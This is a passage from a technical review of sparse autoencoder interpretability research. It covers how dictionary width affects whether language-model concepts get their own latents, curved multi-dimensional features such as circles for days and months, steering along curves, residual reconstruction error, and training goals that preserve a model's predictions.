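The residual error, the part of the activation that the latent fails to reconstruct, can help distinguish the two cases. In the S example, the tilted latent reconstructs (1, 0) as (0.95, 0.22), which contains too much of "short", and (1, 1) as (1.17, 0.28), which contains too little. A probe trained on the residual error could therefore distinguish "short" from other S words, which would show that the activations contain a distinction the latent has blurred. If the model had stored both kinds of word along one shared direction, the probe would find nothing in the residual error to separate them.

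The test needs text in which one concept appears without the other, such as a story about Christmas in July. Otherwise a probe for "Christmas" could succeed by detecting winter. A failed linear probe also wouldn't be conclusive, because the readout for "Christmas" relies on a ReLU to remove false positives.

Researchers could also change the text used to train the autoencoder without changing the language model. Hedging depends on how often features occur together in the autoencoder's training data. If a latent mixes two concepts because of hedging, training on text in which the concepts occur independently should reduce the mixing. The mixing should remain if the language model itself uses a shared direction for both concepts. This test can't work for a strict hierarchy, since no text contains "short" without a word that begins with S.

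Researchers can test whether a model uses a shared arrangement by removing everything else. Prieto and colleagues did this in a small network that learned the relative positions of 1,000 American cities. No two cities occurred together more often than others, so co-occurrence couldn't explain the map-like arrangement inside the network. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the two directions that encode a city's coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only those two. This showed that the network used the coordinates, which a separate latent for each city would have obscured.

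The model's mistakes can also help show whether a merged latent comes from the model or from the autoencoder. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) argues that superposition loses information in practice, and that a model is more likely to make errors when it has to combine features that interfere with one another. If a merged latent reflects the model's own representation, the model should confuse the two concepts more often than other pairs that are equally common and equally related. If the model handles them independently without trouble, the autoencoder more likely merged them.

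## How dictionary width affects whether a concept is isolated

Training a wider dictionary helps isolate rare concepts that had no latent or shared one with their neighbours. But many of the extra latents go to concepts that the narrower dictionary had already isolated. Those concepts may then be split across several latents, or their latents may fail to activate on some examples.

### Rare concepts need wide dictionaries

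The best evidence on the effect of width comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Each dictionary used fewer than 300 active features per token on average (its L0) and explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations.

To find out which concepts had latents, the researchers chose 100–200 chemical elements, and similar numbers of cities, animals and foods. They gave the model a short prompt naming each one and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions singled out the concept. Common concepts usually had a latent and rare ones usually didn't, but wider dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts.

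The cut-off followed a simple rule. A dictionary with N live latents had about even odds of including a concept that occurs once in N tokens. (The true cut-off was slightly rarer.) Live latents are those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the wider dictionaries had many dead ones:

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents | A concept has even odds of a latent if it occurs about |
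|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

A concept that occurs once in 5 million tokens would probably have a latent only in the widest dictionary. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents. Claude could name every London borough, but even in the widest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them.

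A simple model explains why frequency matters so much. Suppose every feature is either on or off, and one latent is enough to reconstruct it. The best dictionary of N latents then covers the N most frequent features, as Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) point out in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. In many kinds of data, the frequency of the nth most common item is roughly proportional to 1/n. If features follow this pattern, the least frequent feature with a latent would have a frequency proportional to 1/N, as in the Claude dictionaries.

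Rare concepts also need more training text. Gao and colleagues trained their dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, in which a concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear about 40 times. They found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew more slowly than the number of latents, n, roughly as n^0.65 for GPT-4. They note that this can't continue indefinitely, because each latent would eventually have almost no examples to learn from.

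It is less clear whether a concept's frequency matters in the autoencoder's training text or in Claude's. The Claude dictionaries were trained on text very similar to Claude's own training text, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other. A missing latent could mean that the autoencoder was trained on too few examples of the concept, or that Claude represents the concept only weakly. Adding examples of a rare concept only to the autoencoder's training text would help distinguish these explanations.

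### Having a latent is not the same as being isolated

The test for whether a concept had a latent was fairly lenient. A latent described as responding to "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely have counted as a Feynman latent. The test also used only one short prompt per concept, so a latent could pass even if it missed many other mentions of the concept. Templeton and colleagues report that they had trouble measuring how reliably latents fire on their concepts. Their results show that wider dictionaries miss fewer concepts, but not that more concepts are each concentrated in a single latent.

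A concept without its own latent may still be recoverable from a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City. Two latents, one for "large non-capital city" and one for "in New York state", would be enough to identify it. A wider dictionary might add a New York City latent without adding any information.

### Reconstruction improves more and more slowly

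Wider dictionaries also reconstruct activations better. Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-4 activations and fitted a formula for the share of variance that a dictionary with n latents misses when k of them are active:

missed share = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k) · n^−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term falls as the dictionary gets wider, while the second is constant for a given k. The table shows the formula's results for two values of k, assuming the formula still holds at 16.8 million latents.

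| Width | Missed share, k = 32 | Missed share, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 51% | 43% |
| 131,072 | 42% | 34% |
| 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
| Constant term alone | 20% | 18% |

Halving the first term takes about 70 times as many latents at k = 32 and 23 times as many at k = 128. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a constant term, but including one greatly improved the fit. They suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise or structure that sparse directions don't capture well. The constant describes the trend at the widths they tested, not a strict limit, since an infinitely wide dictionary would have no error.

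Gao and colleagues warn that comparing reconstruction errors between widths isn't entirely fair, since the wider dictionary can pass on more information about each token. Specifying which 32 latents are active takes about 96 more bits when there are 131,072 to choose from than when there are 16,384.

With k held constant, Gao and colleagues needed more latents to reach the same error on larger models in the GPT-4 family, and adding latents reduced the error less on those models. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-latent dictionary, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute.

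The benefit of width also depends on the layer. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted the width exponent separately for all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 public dictionaries. The exponent dipped in the middle layers and peaked about five-sixths of the way through each model. At that depth it was within about 0.03 of the 0.181 that Gao and colleagues' formula gives for k = 50. Gao and colleagues took their GPT-4 activations from the same relative depth, so their formula may overstate the benefit of width in middle layers. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer of Claude as a likely place to find abstract concepts.

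The comparison is limited because most layers had dictionaries of only two widths and the amount of training varied with width. Zaher and colleagues could predict a layer's exponent from the shape of its activations. Layers with more strongly curved activations gained less from width. The next section covers curved features and what dictionaries fail to reconstruct.

### Latents that go to familiar features

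In the simple model of on/off features, each additional latent covers the next most frequent feature. That changes if adding more latents to one common feature keeps lowering the loss. When Michaud and colleagues trained L1 autoencoders on points around a circle, each latent covered an arc, and the loss kept falling as dozens of latents divided the circle into smaller arcs.

Suppose the loss on a feature that can use many latents falls as n^−β when n latents cover it, and the frequency of the ith most common feature falls as i^−(1+α). If β is smaller than α, the share of latents that go to new features shrinks towards zero as the dictionary gets wider. In one simulation, only the most common feature could use more than one latent. A dictionary of 100 million latents covered just 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents went to the most common one.

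It isn't known whether real dictionaries do this. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off after a few latents, so there was little reason to add more. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because they don't know how often a language model's features occur or what shapes they have.

The frequency rule found in Claude also doesn't show whether latents mostly go to new features or to features that already have latents. In their model, the frequency of the rarest feature with a latent falls as N^−(1+α) in the first case and as N^−(1+β) in the second. Either would be close to the observed 1/N if α or β, respectively, were small.

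In the toy network that Bereska and colleagues tested, the number of effective features kept growing with dictionary width only when the sparsity penalty was weak. They attribute this growth to splitting.

### Better descriptions, worse isolation

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tested the effect of width more directly. They trained over 200 dictionaries of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The main results are for Gemma:

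| Measure | Effect of a wider dictionary |
|---|---|
| Model's predictions from reconstructed activations | Generally better for every design |
| Predicting where a latent fires from a written description | Generally better for every design |
| Absorption of first letters | Worse for every design, but only slightly for Matryoshka |
| Removing an unwanted concept by zeroing a few latents | Worse for most designs, better for Matryoshka |
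| Detecting a concept with one latent | Little clear difference |

The second and third rows are consistent because a latent that fires only on "short" is easy to describe, even if the latent for words beginning with S no longer fires on that word. The latents in a wide dictionary can therefore be easier to understand individually, even though a given concept is harder to find.

To test whether a concept can be removed, researchers train a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it can use gender as well as profession. They then set the latents most closely associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set of men and women in both professions. If accuracy rises from 60% to 74%, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 95%, the score is the 14-point gain divided by the 35-point gap between 60% and 95%, or 0.4. A high score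 requires a few latents to contain most of the information about gender and little about profession.

Most designs without a hierarchy scored worse as the dictionary got wider, even when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of zeroed latents from 5 to 500. They varied it because zeroing 20 latents affects a smaller fraction of a wider dictionary, which could explain the lower scores. The ReLU design was an exception between widths of 16,000 and 65,000 latents, where it improved from a very low score. The researchers suspect that splitting and absorption cause the general decline, but they didn't test this separately.

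Training may also explain part of the pattern, because every dictionary saw the same 500 million tokens, which left each latent in a wide dictionary with fewer examples to learn from. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since many scores for the 16,000-latent dictionaries were already close to their final values after 50 million tokens. The Gemma Scope dictionaries, whose training did vary with width, also showed the same pattern up to about a million latents, with reconstruction and descriptions improving while absorption and concept removal got worse.

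Results for one-latent probes are less consistent. Gao and colleagues found that wider dictionaries for GPT-2 Small generally did better on 61 tasks. But Karvonen and colleagues found little difference between widths on 35 tasks, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports that the best width for GPT-2 Small varied across eight datasets.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers chose and measured the latents. Gao and colleagues fitted a probe to every latent and kept the best result, which gives a wider dictionary more chances to succeed. They also measured each latent's value before the TopK cut-off, so a latent could score well on tokens where it didn't fire. Karvonen and colleagues chose the latent by its average activation and used its value after the cut-off. Their method is closer to how people use latents in practice, but they describe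 its results as noisy.

### New information and refinements

The mixed results make sense if some of the extra latents capture new information and others only refine what the smaller dictionary already captured. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues separate the two with a method they call stitching, in which they add a latent from a large dictionary to a small one and check whether the reconstruction improves.

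For example, a small dictionary might have one latent along (1, 0). It reconstructs the activation (4, 3) as (4, 0), with a squared error of 9. Adding a latent that fires at 3 along (0, 1) reduces the error to 0, so this latent contributes new information. If we instead add a second latent that fires at 4 along (1, 0), the reconstruction becomes (8, 0) and the error rises to 25. This latent duplicates content the dictionary already captures, so it can replace the original latent but shouldn't be added to it.

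Leask and colleagues used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents each. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they classed a latent as new if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new relative to the smallest. Adding these 657 latents to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%.

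One of the larger dictionary's new latents fired on "make sure" and had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary. Where this latent fired, the smaller dictionary's error was 22% higher than elsewhere, and the larger dictionary's was 13% higher. The smaller dictionary evidently failed to capture something about the phrase.

The remaining 879 latents resembled existing ones. Swapping them in mostly reduced the number of latents that fired, as we would expect if they split or combined concepts the smaller dictionary already covered.

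The cut-off of 0.7 is a rule of thumb, and the researchers lowered it to 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. A latent that combines three perpendicular directions equally has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with each of them, so the 0.7 cut-off would wrongly count it as new even if the smaller dictionary had all three. The drop in error is better evidence of new information than the number of latents below the cut-off.

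### Taking latents apart

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one. To see how common such combinations were, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-dictionary" had 2,304 latents, used an average of four to reconstruct each of the 49,152 directions, and explained 55% of their variance.

The parts were often meaningful. A latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar width. Many latents in the wide dictionary are therefore at least partly combinations of latents from a narrow one.

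A figure of 55% is far above chance. If the directions and the meta-latents were all random, the best four meta-latents would explain only about 5% of the variance of a direction in 768 dimensions. But the unexplained 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German-speaking scientists.

A latent that shares directions with other latents isn't necessarily just a combination of them. The latent for "short" contains the S direction because of absorption, but it also contains a direction of its own. Similarly, the language model may use "Einstein" as a single variable even if its direction overlaps with those for "scientist" and "German". The meta-dictionary describes how the decoder directions are arranged, but it doesn't show which parts the model uses separately.

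### What a canonical unit requires

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a wide enough dictionary would return the features the model really has. Leask and colleagues call such features canonical units if the set meets three conditions:

- It is unique, so there are no equally good alternatives.
- It is complete, so no necessary feature is missing.
- Its members are atomic, so none of them can be divided into simpler features.

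The stitching experiments show that the smaller dictionaries aren't complete, and the missing London boroughs suggest that even 34 million latents aren't enough for a complete dictionary of Claude 3 Sonnet. The meta-dictionary suggests that many latents in the wider dictionaries aren't atomic. Adding latents to make a dictionary more complete tends to make its latents less atomic. The dictionaries aren't unique either, since each width produces a different list of latents and no width is clearly the right one.

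These are failures of sparse autoencoders, and they don't show that language models lack canonical units. Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether such units exist. They studied only two fairly small models, and none of their dictionaries were as wide as those for Claude.

### Whether the same latents return

Even at a fixed width, different training runs can learn different latents because each starts from random weights. If a concept has a clean latent in one run but is spread over several in the next, its isolation in the first run was partly due to chance.

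Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents in their GPT-2 Small dictionaries had a close match in another dictionary of the same width, but their paper doesn't specify whether the two dictionaries differed only in their random seed. They counted two latents as a close match if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45°. At that angle, projecting one direction onto the other keeps only half of its squared length. The average similarity between Bushnaq and colleagues' transcoders with different seeds was 0.81, which corresponds to an angle of about 36°.

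A dictionary that scores well may not learn the same latents when it is retrained with a different seed. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers forced dictionary directions to stay close to their random starting points. These dictionaries scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Two such dictionaries with different seeds would have few directions in common, even if their scores were almost the same.

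Groups of latents may be more stable across training runs than single latents. On an evenly filled circle, like the one Michaud and colleagues used, turning all the latents by the same angle doesn't change the loss, so the random seed can determine where each latent's arc begins, while the circle's plane stays the same. If the circle represented the months, one run might have a latent for December to February and another a latent for January to March. Both dictionaries would represent the months equally well, but only the first would have a latent for winter in the northern hemisphere.

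Best-match similarity would partly hide this difference. With four evenly spaced latents, a latent's best match in another run can be up to 45° away, with a cosine similarity of 0.71. With 24 latents, the best match is never more than 7.5° away, and the similarity is at least 0.99. The wider dictionary would look more reproducible only because its latents are packed more closely.

The argument applies only where latents can rotate without changing the loss. If an on/off feature has its own direction, the sparsity penalty usually favours that direction, so a latent for it should appear in most training runs. Researchers could test this in a language model by training several dictionaries that differ only in their random seed, then comparing individual latent directions and the subspaces spanned by small groups of similar latents. The groups must be small because any 768 independent directions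 span GPT-2 Small's entire activation space.

A latent that recurs isn't necessarily a feature of the model, and Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that recurrence alone doesn't validate a latent's meaning. For example, the fragments that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small were similar between runs but seemed to have no meaning.

### The best width depends on the concept

A narrow dictionary tends to merge or miss concepts, while a wide one tends to split them or leave gaps in them. The width at which this shift happens depends on how common the concept and its narrower parts are.

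For example, suppose that one token in 10,000 names a chemical element, that there are 100 elements, and that the ith most common element has a frequency proportional to 1/i. We treat the rule from Claude as a sharp cut-off, so a concept gets a latent once the number of live latents exceeds the average number of tokens between its occurrences. We also assume the worst case for absorption, in which the general "chemical element" latent does not activate on any element that has its own latent.

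| Live latents | Elements with their own latent | Recall of the general latent |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | No latent |
| 20,000 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 1 million | 19 | 0.32 |
| 10 million | 100 | 0 |

A dictionary isolates the general concept best with 10,000 to about 50,000 live latents, but it needs about 2.6 million to isolate the 50th most common element, so no single width is right for both. Real absorption is rarely this complete, and nobody has tested the frequency rule on dictionaries this narrow for Claude, so the exact numbers shouldn't be taken literally.

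The Claude dictionaries contain a real case of the same conflict. The narrowest, with 1 million latents, had one latent for San Francisco. The next, with 4 million, had two, and the widest had eleven. But Templeton and colleagues also found a group of earthquake latents in the two wider dictionaries that had no counterpart in the narrowest, so the added width helped with that concept.

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that works best for the task. A Matryoshka dictionary contains nested dictionaries of several widths, which may be why it degrades less as it grows. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 uses this nested training for its Gemma 3 dictionaries, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). However, the smaller nested dictionaries are still prone to hedging, and someone has to decide which level to read a concept from.

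If researchers have labelled examples of a concept, they can choose a dictionary width by measuring precision and recall at each width. They can't do this for a concept that nobody has thought to label, and Peng and colleagues consider finding such concepts the main strength of sparse autoencoders.

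## Concepts that no single direction carries, and what a dictionary leaves out

Choosing the right width can isolate a concept only if one direction is enough to represent it. One direction isn't enough for the days of the week. A dictionary may have a clean latent for each day, but no single one of those latents contains the order of the days, which a model also needs to work out what comes two days after Saturday.

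### When a feature needs several dimensions

Any arrangement in a plane is a sum of two directions, so we need a rule for when two directions belong to one feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

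- The parts are independent, so the value of one carries no information about the other. The latitude and longitude of a place might be an example.
- The parts never occur together, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in this way. A circle is irreducible. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has a horizontal coordinate of 0.6, its vertical coordinate must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the two coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the circle doesn't change that. The circle also fails the second condition, because a straight line meets it in at most two points.

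The strict definition would count seven separate points on a circle, one for each day of the week, as reducible, because a line through two of them contains two-sevenths of the data if all days are equally common. Engels and colleagues therefore use two graded measures. One is the smallest amount of information that the two coordinates share under any rotation, and the other is the largest fraction of points in a narrow band around one line. For the days of the week in GPT-2 Small, these were 0.95 bits and 48%, which made the days harder to split than most of the other groups they tested.

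### Circles for days and months

To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped a sparse autoencoder's latents by how similar their decoder directions were. They reasoned that the sparsity penalty favours representing an irreducible feature with many latents over using two that always fire together, and that some of those many latents must then point in similar directions. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, for example, neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62. They then reconstructed activations from one group of latents at a time and looked at the main directions in which the reconstructions varied.

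In GPT-2 Small, this method revealed the days, the months and the years of the 20th century, each arranged in order around a circle. It also revealed the days and months in Mistral 7B. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2 Small, the days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th by a combined score, though another way of combining the measures put the months at 105th. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples and don't know whether such examples are rare or the method misses them.

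Researchers tested whether models use the circles of days and months by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 prompts about days correctly and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation. When they tried other points in the plane, inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

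Moving the layer 8 activation within the plane they had found from the latents also shifted the model's raw scores towards the new answer, by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. In layer 6, the plane from the latents produced a shift of 2.32, while the directly fitted circle had almost no effect. The latents had therefore preserved the right structure, although no single latent represented it.

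A circle doesn't guarantee that a model can do this arithmetic. GPT-2 Small has circles for both days and months, but it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days and 10 of the 144 about months.

### A curve that counts characters

Some quantities lie along more complicated curves. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model's input consists of tokens, but it has to count the characters in the current line, compare that count with the line width and check whether the next word fits.

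The model's average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. The model therefore doesn't store the count along one direction, even though a linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the count.

One advantage of the extra dimensions is resolution. If the model placed 150 counts at equal intervals along a ray, the activation for the last count would have to be far longer than the activation for the first, or neighbouring counts would be hard to tell apart. A curve can keep neighbours apart while all the activations stay about the same length.

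The other advantage is that the model can compare two counts. Attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that compare tokens, do this with a dot product. If the current count and the line width were single numbers, a head could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising as the count grew. If the count and width are instead angles c and w on a circle, the head can rotate one of them by a fixed angle δ, and the dot product becomes cos(w − c − δ). This is largest when w − c = δ, which happens when a particular number of characters remains. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the curves in roughly this way, each with its own offset.

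They also showed that the model uses the curve. In a prompt that ended 42 characters into a line, they replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count, within the six dimensions only. This was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting the curve's main dimensions had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break.

The exact shape is less certain than its role. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a later study of line breaking, reports that a fixed helix fit a model's activations poorly over counts from 20 to 300, with an R² of 0.18.

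### Spanning a curve and tiling it

Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents for the character count in a dictionary of 10 million. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges get wider at higher counts. Two or three are usually active at once. Their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between their ranges, so the ten latents can reconstruct the whole curve with only slight kinks.

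*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways a dictionary can represent a manifold, meaning a curve or curved surface. The dictionary can span the manifold with a small, fixed group of latents that work like coordinate axes and fire together at every point, or tile it with latents that each cover a small region.

For activations on a circle of radius 1, the reconstruction error depends on the number of latents. Suppose that n latents have evenly spaced directions and only the one nearest the activation fires. If the angle between the activation and that latent's direction is φ, the best latent value is cos φ and the squared error is sin² φ. The angle is at most 180°/n, so the worst squared error is sin²(180°/n).

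| Latents | Worst squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 18% |
| 8 | 15% | 5.0% |
| 16 | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.96% | 0.32% |

If only one latent may fire at a time, we need 32 latents to keep the squared error below 1% at every point on the circle, or 19 to keep it below 1% on average. If two may fire at once, three directions at 120° to one another reconstruct every point exactly. Two directions would be enough if latent values could be negative, or if a fixed offset moved the whole circle into the positive range. But the offset would also be added on tokens unrelated to the circle, and the two latents would have to fire there to cancel it.

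Tiling a surface takes many more latents. On a sphere, keeping the worst squared error to 1% requires at least 399 latents if only one may fire at a time, but four latents can reconstruct the sphere exactly if three may fire together.

Bhalla and colleagues tested which solution dictionaries learn in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five designs with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, then reconstructed manifolds for concepts such as colours, temperatures and years from a growing number of latents. The dictionaries had learned a mixture of overlapping and partly redundant latents, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution, rather than compact spanning groups or neat tilings. The explained variance levelled off only when there were many more latents than dimensions, so the groups weren't compact. The tiling wasn't neat either, since most dictionaries had some latents that fired on years with a particular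 final digit and others that carried information about the decade.

In artificial data with 48 known manifolds, dictionaries came closest to spanning the manifolds when L0, the number of active latents, was about four. With fewer active latents, the manifolds were split among unrelated groups of latents, and with more, redundant latents fired together.

Descriptions of single latents can give no sign of a manifold. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The automatic descriptions of its latents include words beginning with "Port", the token "Horde" and statistical correlation, but none mentions rhyme.

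Researchers can try to reassemble the groups afterwards. Comparing decoder directions worked for Engels and colleagues' circles, but it failed to separate colours, days and temperatures in Bhalla and colleagues' test. This method can miss that two latents belong to the same feature, because latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Measures of which latents tend to fire together, or tend not to, worked better. Bhalla and colleagues also found that different dictionaries gave closely matching shapes for a manifold even when their individual latents didn't match, which supports the earlier suggestion that groups of latents are more stable than single ones. But they consider regrouping an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to several things.

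### Why steering in a straight line can fail

Researchers often steer a model by adding a fixed direction to its activations. When the activations lie on a circle, the effect depends on the starting point. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced, with Monday at 0° and Thursday at 154°, and that the model reads the day from the angle, as Mistral seemed to. Adding the Thursday direction at full strength to a Monday activation gives a point at 77°, halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, and less than half as far from the centre as a real day. Thursday becomes the nearest day only when we add more than 1.8 times its direction.

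Subtracting the Monday direction first would solve the problem only for activations that start at Monday. Moving every day forward by three requires a rotation, which adding a fixed vector can't produce.

The points along a straight path can also be unlike any activation the model normally computes. Goodfire showed this in a small model that predicts images of a car in a valley. The model represents the car's position along a curve, and moving the activation along that curve moved the car smoothly over the hills. Moving the activation in a straight line between two positions produced garbled images, or made the car jump to a third position where the line crossed another part of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama in short steps between the average activations for neighbouring values, and the words for temperature or age changed smoothly. Long straight paths can work, but they are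 risky when the curve bends.

### The error that remains

Researchers also call a dictionary's residual error its dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error in public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, with L0 held near 60, they modeled the unexplained variance as a power law in dictionary width plus a constant. The constant was positive, as in Gao and colleagues' fit for GPT-4, so if this trend holds, widening the dictionary would never remove all the error.

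They then fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the original activation. It explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. If a dictionary misses 20% of an activation's variance and a linear map can predict half of the error, adding the prediction to the reconstruction leaves about 10% unexplained. The map isn't sparse, so it doesn't identify any missing concepts, but its success suggests that dictionaries do badly in whole regions of activation space. The predicted error pointed in a substantially different direction from the activation, so the effect isn't just the known tendency of autoencoders to return values that are too small.

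The linear part of the error shrank as dictionaries got wider. In the middle layers, the remaining nonlinear part stayed about the same size at a given L0. Engels and colleagues suggest that the total error comes from three sources:

- features that don't have a latent yet
- dense content, such as noise, that a few directions can't represent
- mistakes by the autoencoder itself, such as wrong latent values

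Only the first source should shrink steadily as the dictionary gets wider, which would explain another of their findings. Larger dictionaries mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, and multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on each token by one fixed number predicts a larger dictionary's errors well. Suppose missing features contribute 10 units of error on each of two tokens, while the other sources contribute 40 on the first and 5 on the second. A wider dictionary that halves the error from missing features reduces the totals from 50 and 15 to 45 and 10, so the first token still has a much larger error than the second.

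Two small differences also suggest that the linear part contains more of the missing features. A new autoencoder trained on the linear part missed 54% of its variance, compared with 59% for one trained on the nonlinear part, and its latents were slightly easier to describe. A stronger encoder reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so the simplicity of the usual encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause of that part.

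### What the constant does not prove

Nobody has proved that the constant in these fits comes from superposition. Interference between overlapping features could make an autoencoder return wrong values, but dense noise could leave a constant error even in a model with no overlapping features, and the data don't yet show which explanation is right.

Curved features are another possible cause, though a circle can't produce a constant error, because the average error in the example above falls roughly as 1/n² and so approaches zero. With one active latent, the error on a D-dimensional surface falls roughly as n^(−2/D). If D is 20, doubling the number of latents reduces the error by only about 7%. Over the limited range of widths researchers have tested, such a slow decline could look like a constant.

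Engels and colleagues found that, outside the middle layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries got wider instead of staying flat, though they had few dictionaries to compare.

### Variance and importance

Explained variance also weights all squared error equally, whether or not later layers use the missing information. Suppose an activation is (10a, b), where a and b are independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and later layers use only b. A dictionary that reconstructs the first coordinate perfectly and omits the second explains 100/101 of the variance, about 99%, but loses everything the later layers use.

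To address this, Braun, Taylor and colleagues changed the training goal in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). They put the autoencoder's reconstruction back into GPT-2 Small and trained the autoencoder to preserve the model's predictions. They trained another version to preserve the activations in later layers as well. The table compares three dictionaries for the same layer, each of which started with 46,080 latents.

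| Training goal | L0 | Live latents | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Preserve predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Preserve predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary dictionary needed about two and a half times as many active latents as the second version to preserve the model's predictions equally well. Its latents also had closer neighbours, which suggests more splitting. Braun and colleagues describe one direction that had little effect on the model's output, which the ordinary dictionary represented faithfully but the third version did not. An ordinary dictionary can therefore use latents for content that hardly matters to the model's predictions.

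The new goals have drawbacks. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, and the second dictionary's latents varied with the random seed. That dictionary also reconstructed later activations badly, so the model may have reached similar predictions through different computations. The third version largely avoided this reconstruction problem. "Important" here means important for predicting ordinary text, so a feature that matters only in rare situations could still lose its latent.

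### A small component with a large effect

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) examined which internal representations a model can report in words. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers estimated how a small change to an activation affects the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later, averaged over many texts. This gave one direction per token. They then split a concept's vector into a sum of up to 16 token directions and a remainder.

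*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the token component typically held only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. At every token position, they swapped in another item along either the token component of the concept vectors or the remainder. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped along the token component and 5% when they swapped along the remainder.

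The researchers scaled both changes to the same size, although the token component is naturally only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the comparison doesn't reflect their natural proportions. They had also chosen the token directions for their effect on the output, so these directions should have some advantage in naming things.

A test of reasoning is more informative, because the concept never appears in the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without naming it. Swapping the token direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such prompts, the token component accounted for roughly 10–15% of the hidden concept's variance, and swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest of the concept's representation worked in 28% of cases, which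 fell to 6% when the researchers blocked its effect on the token component.

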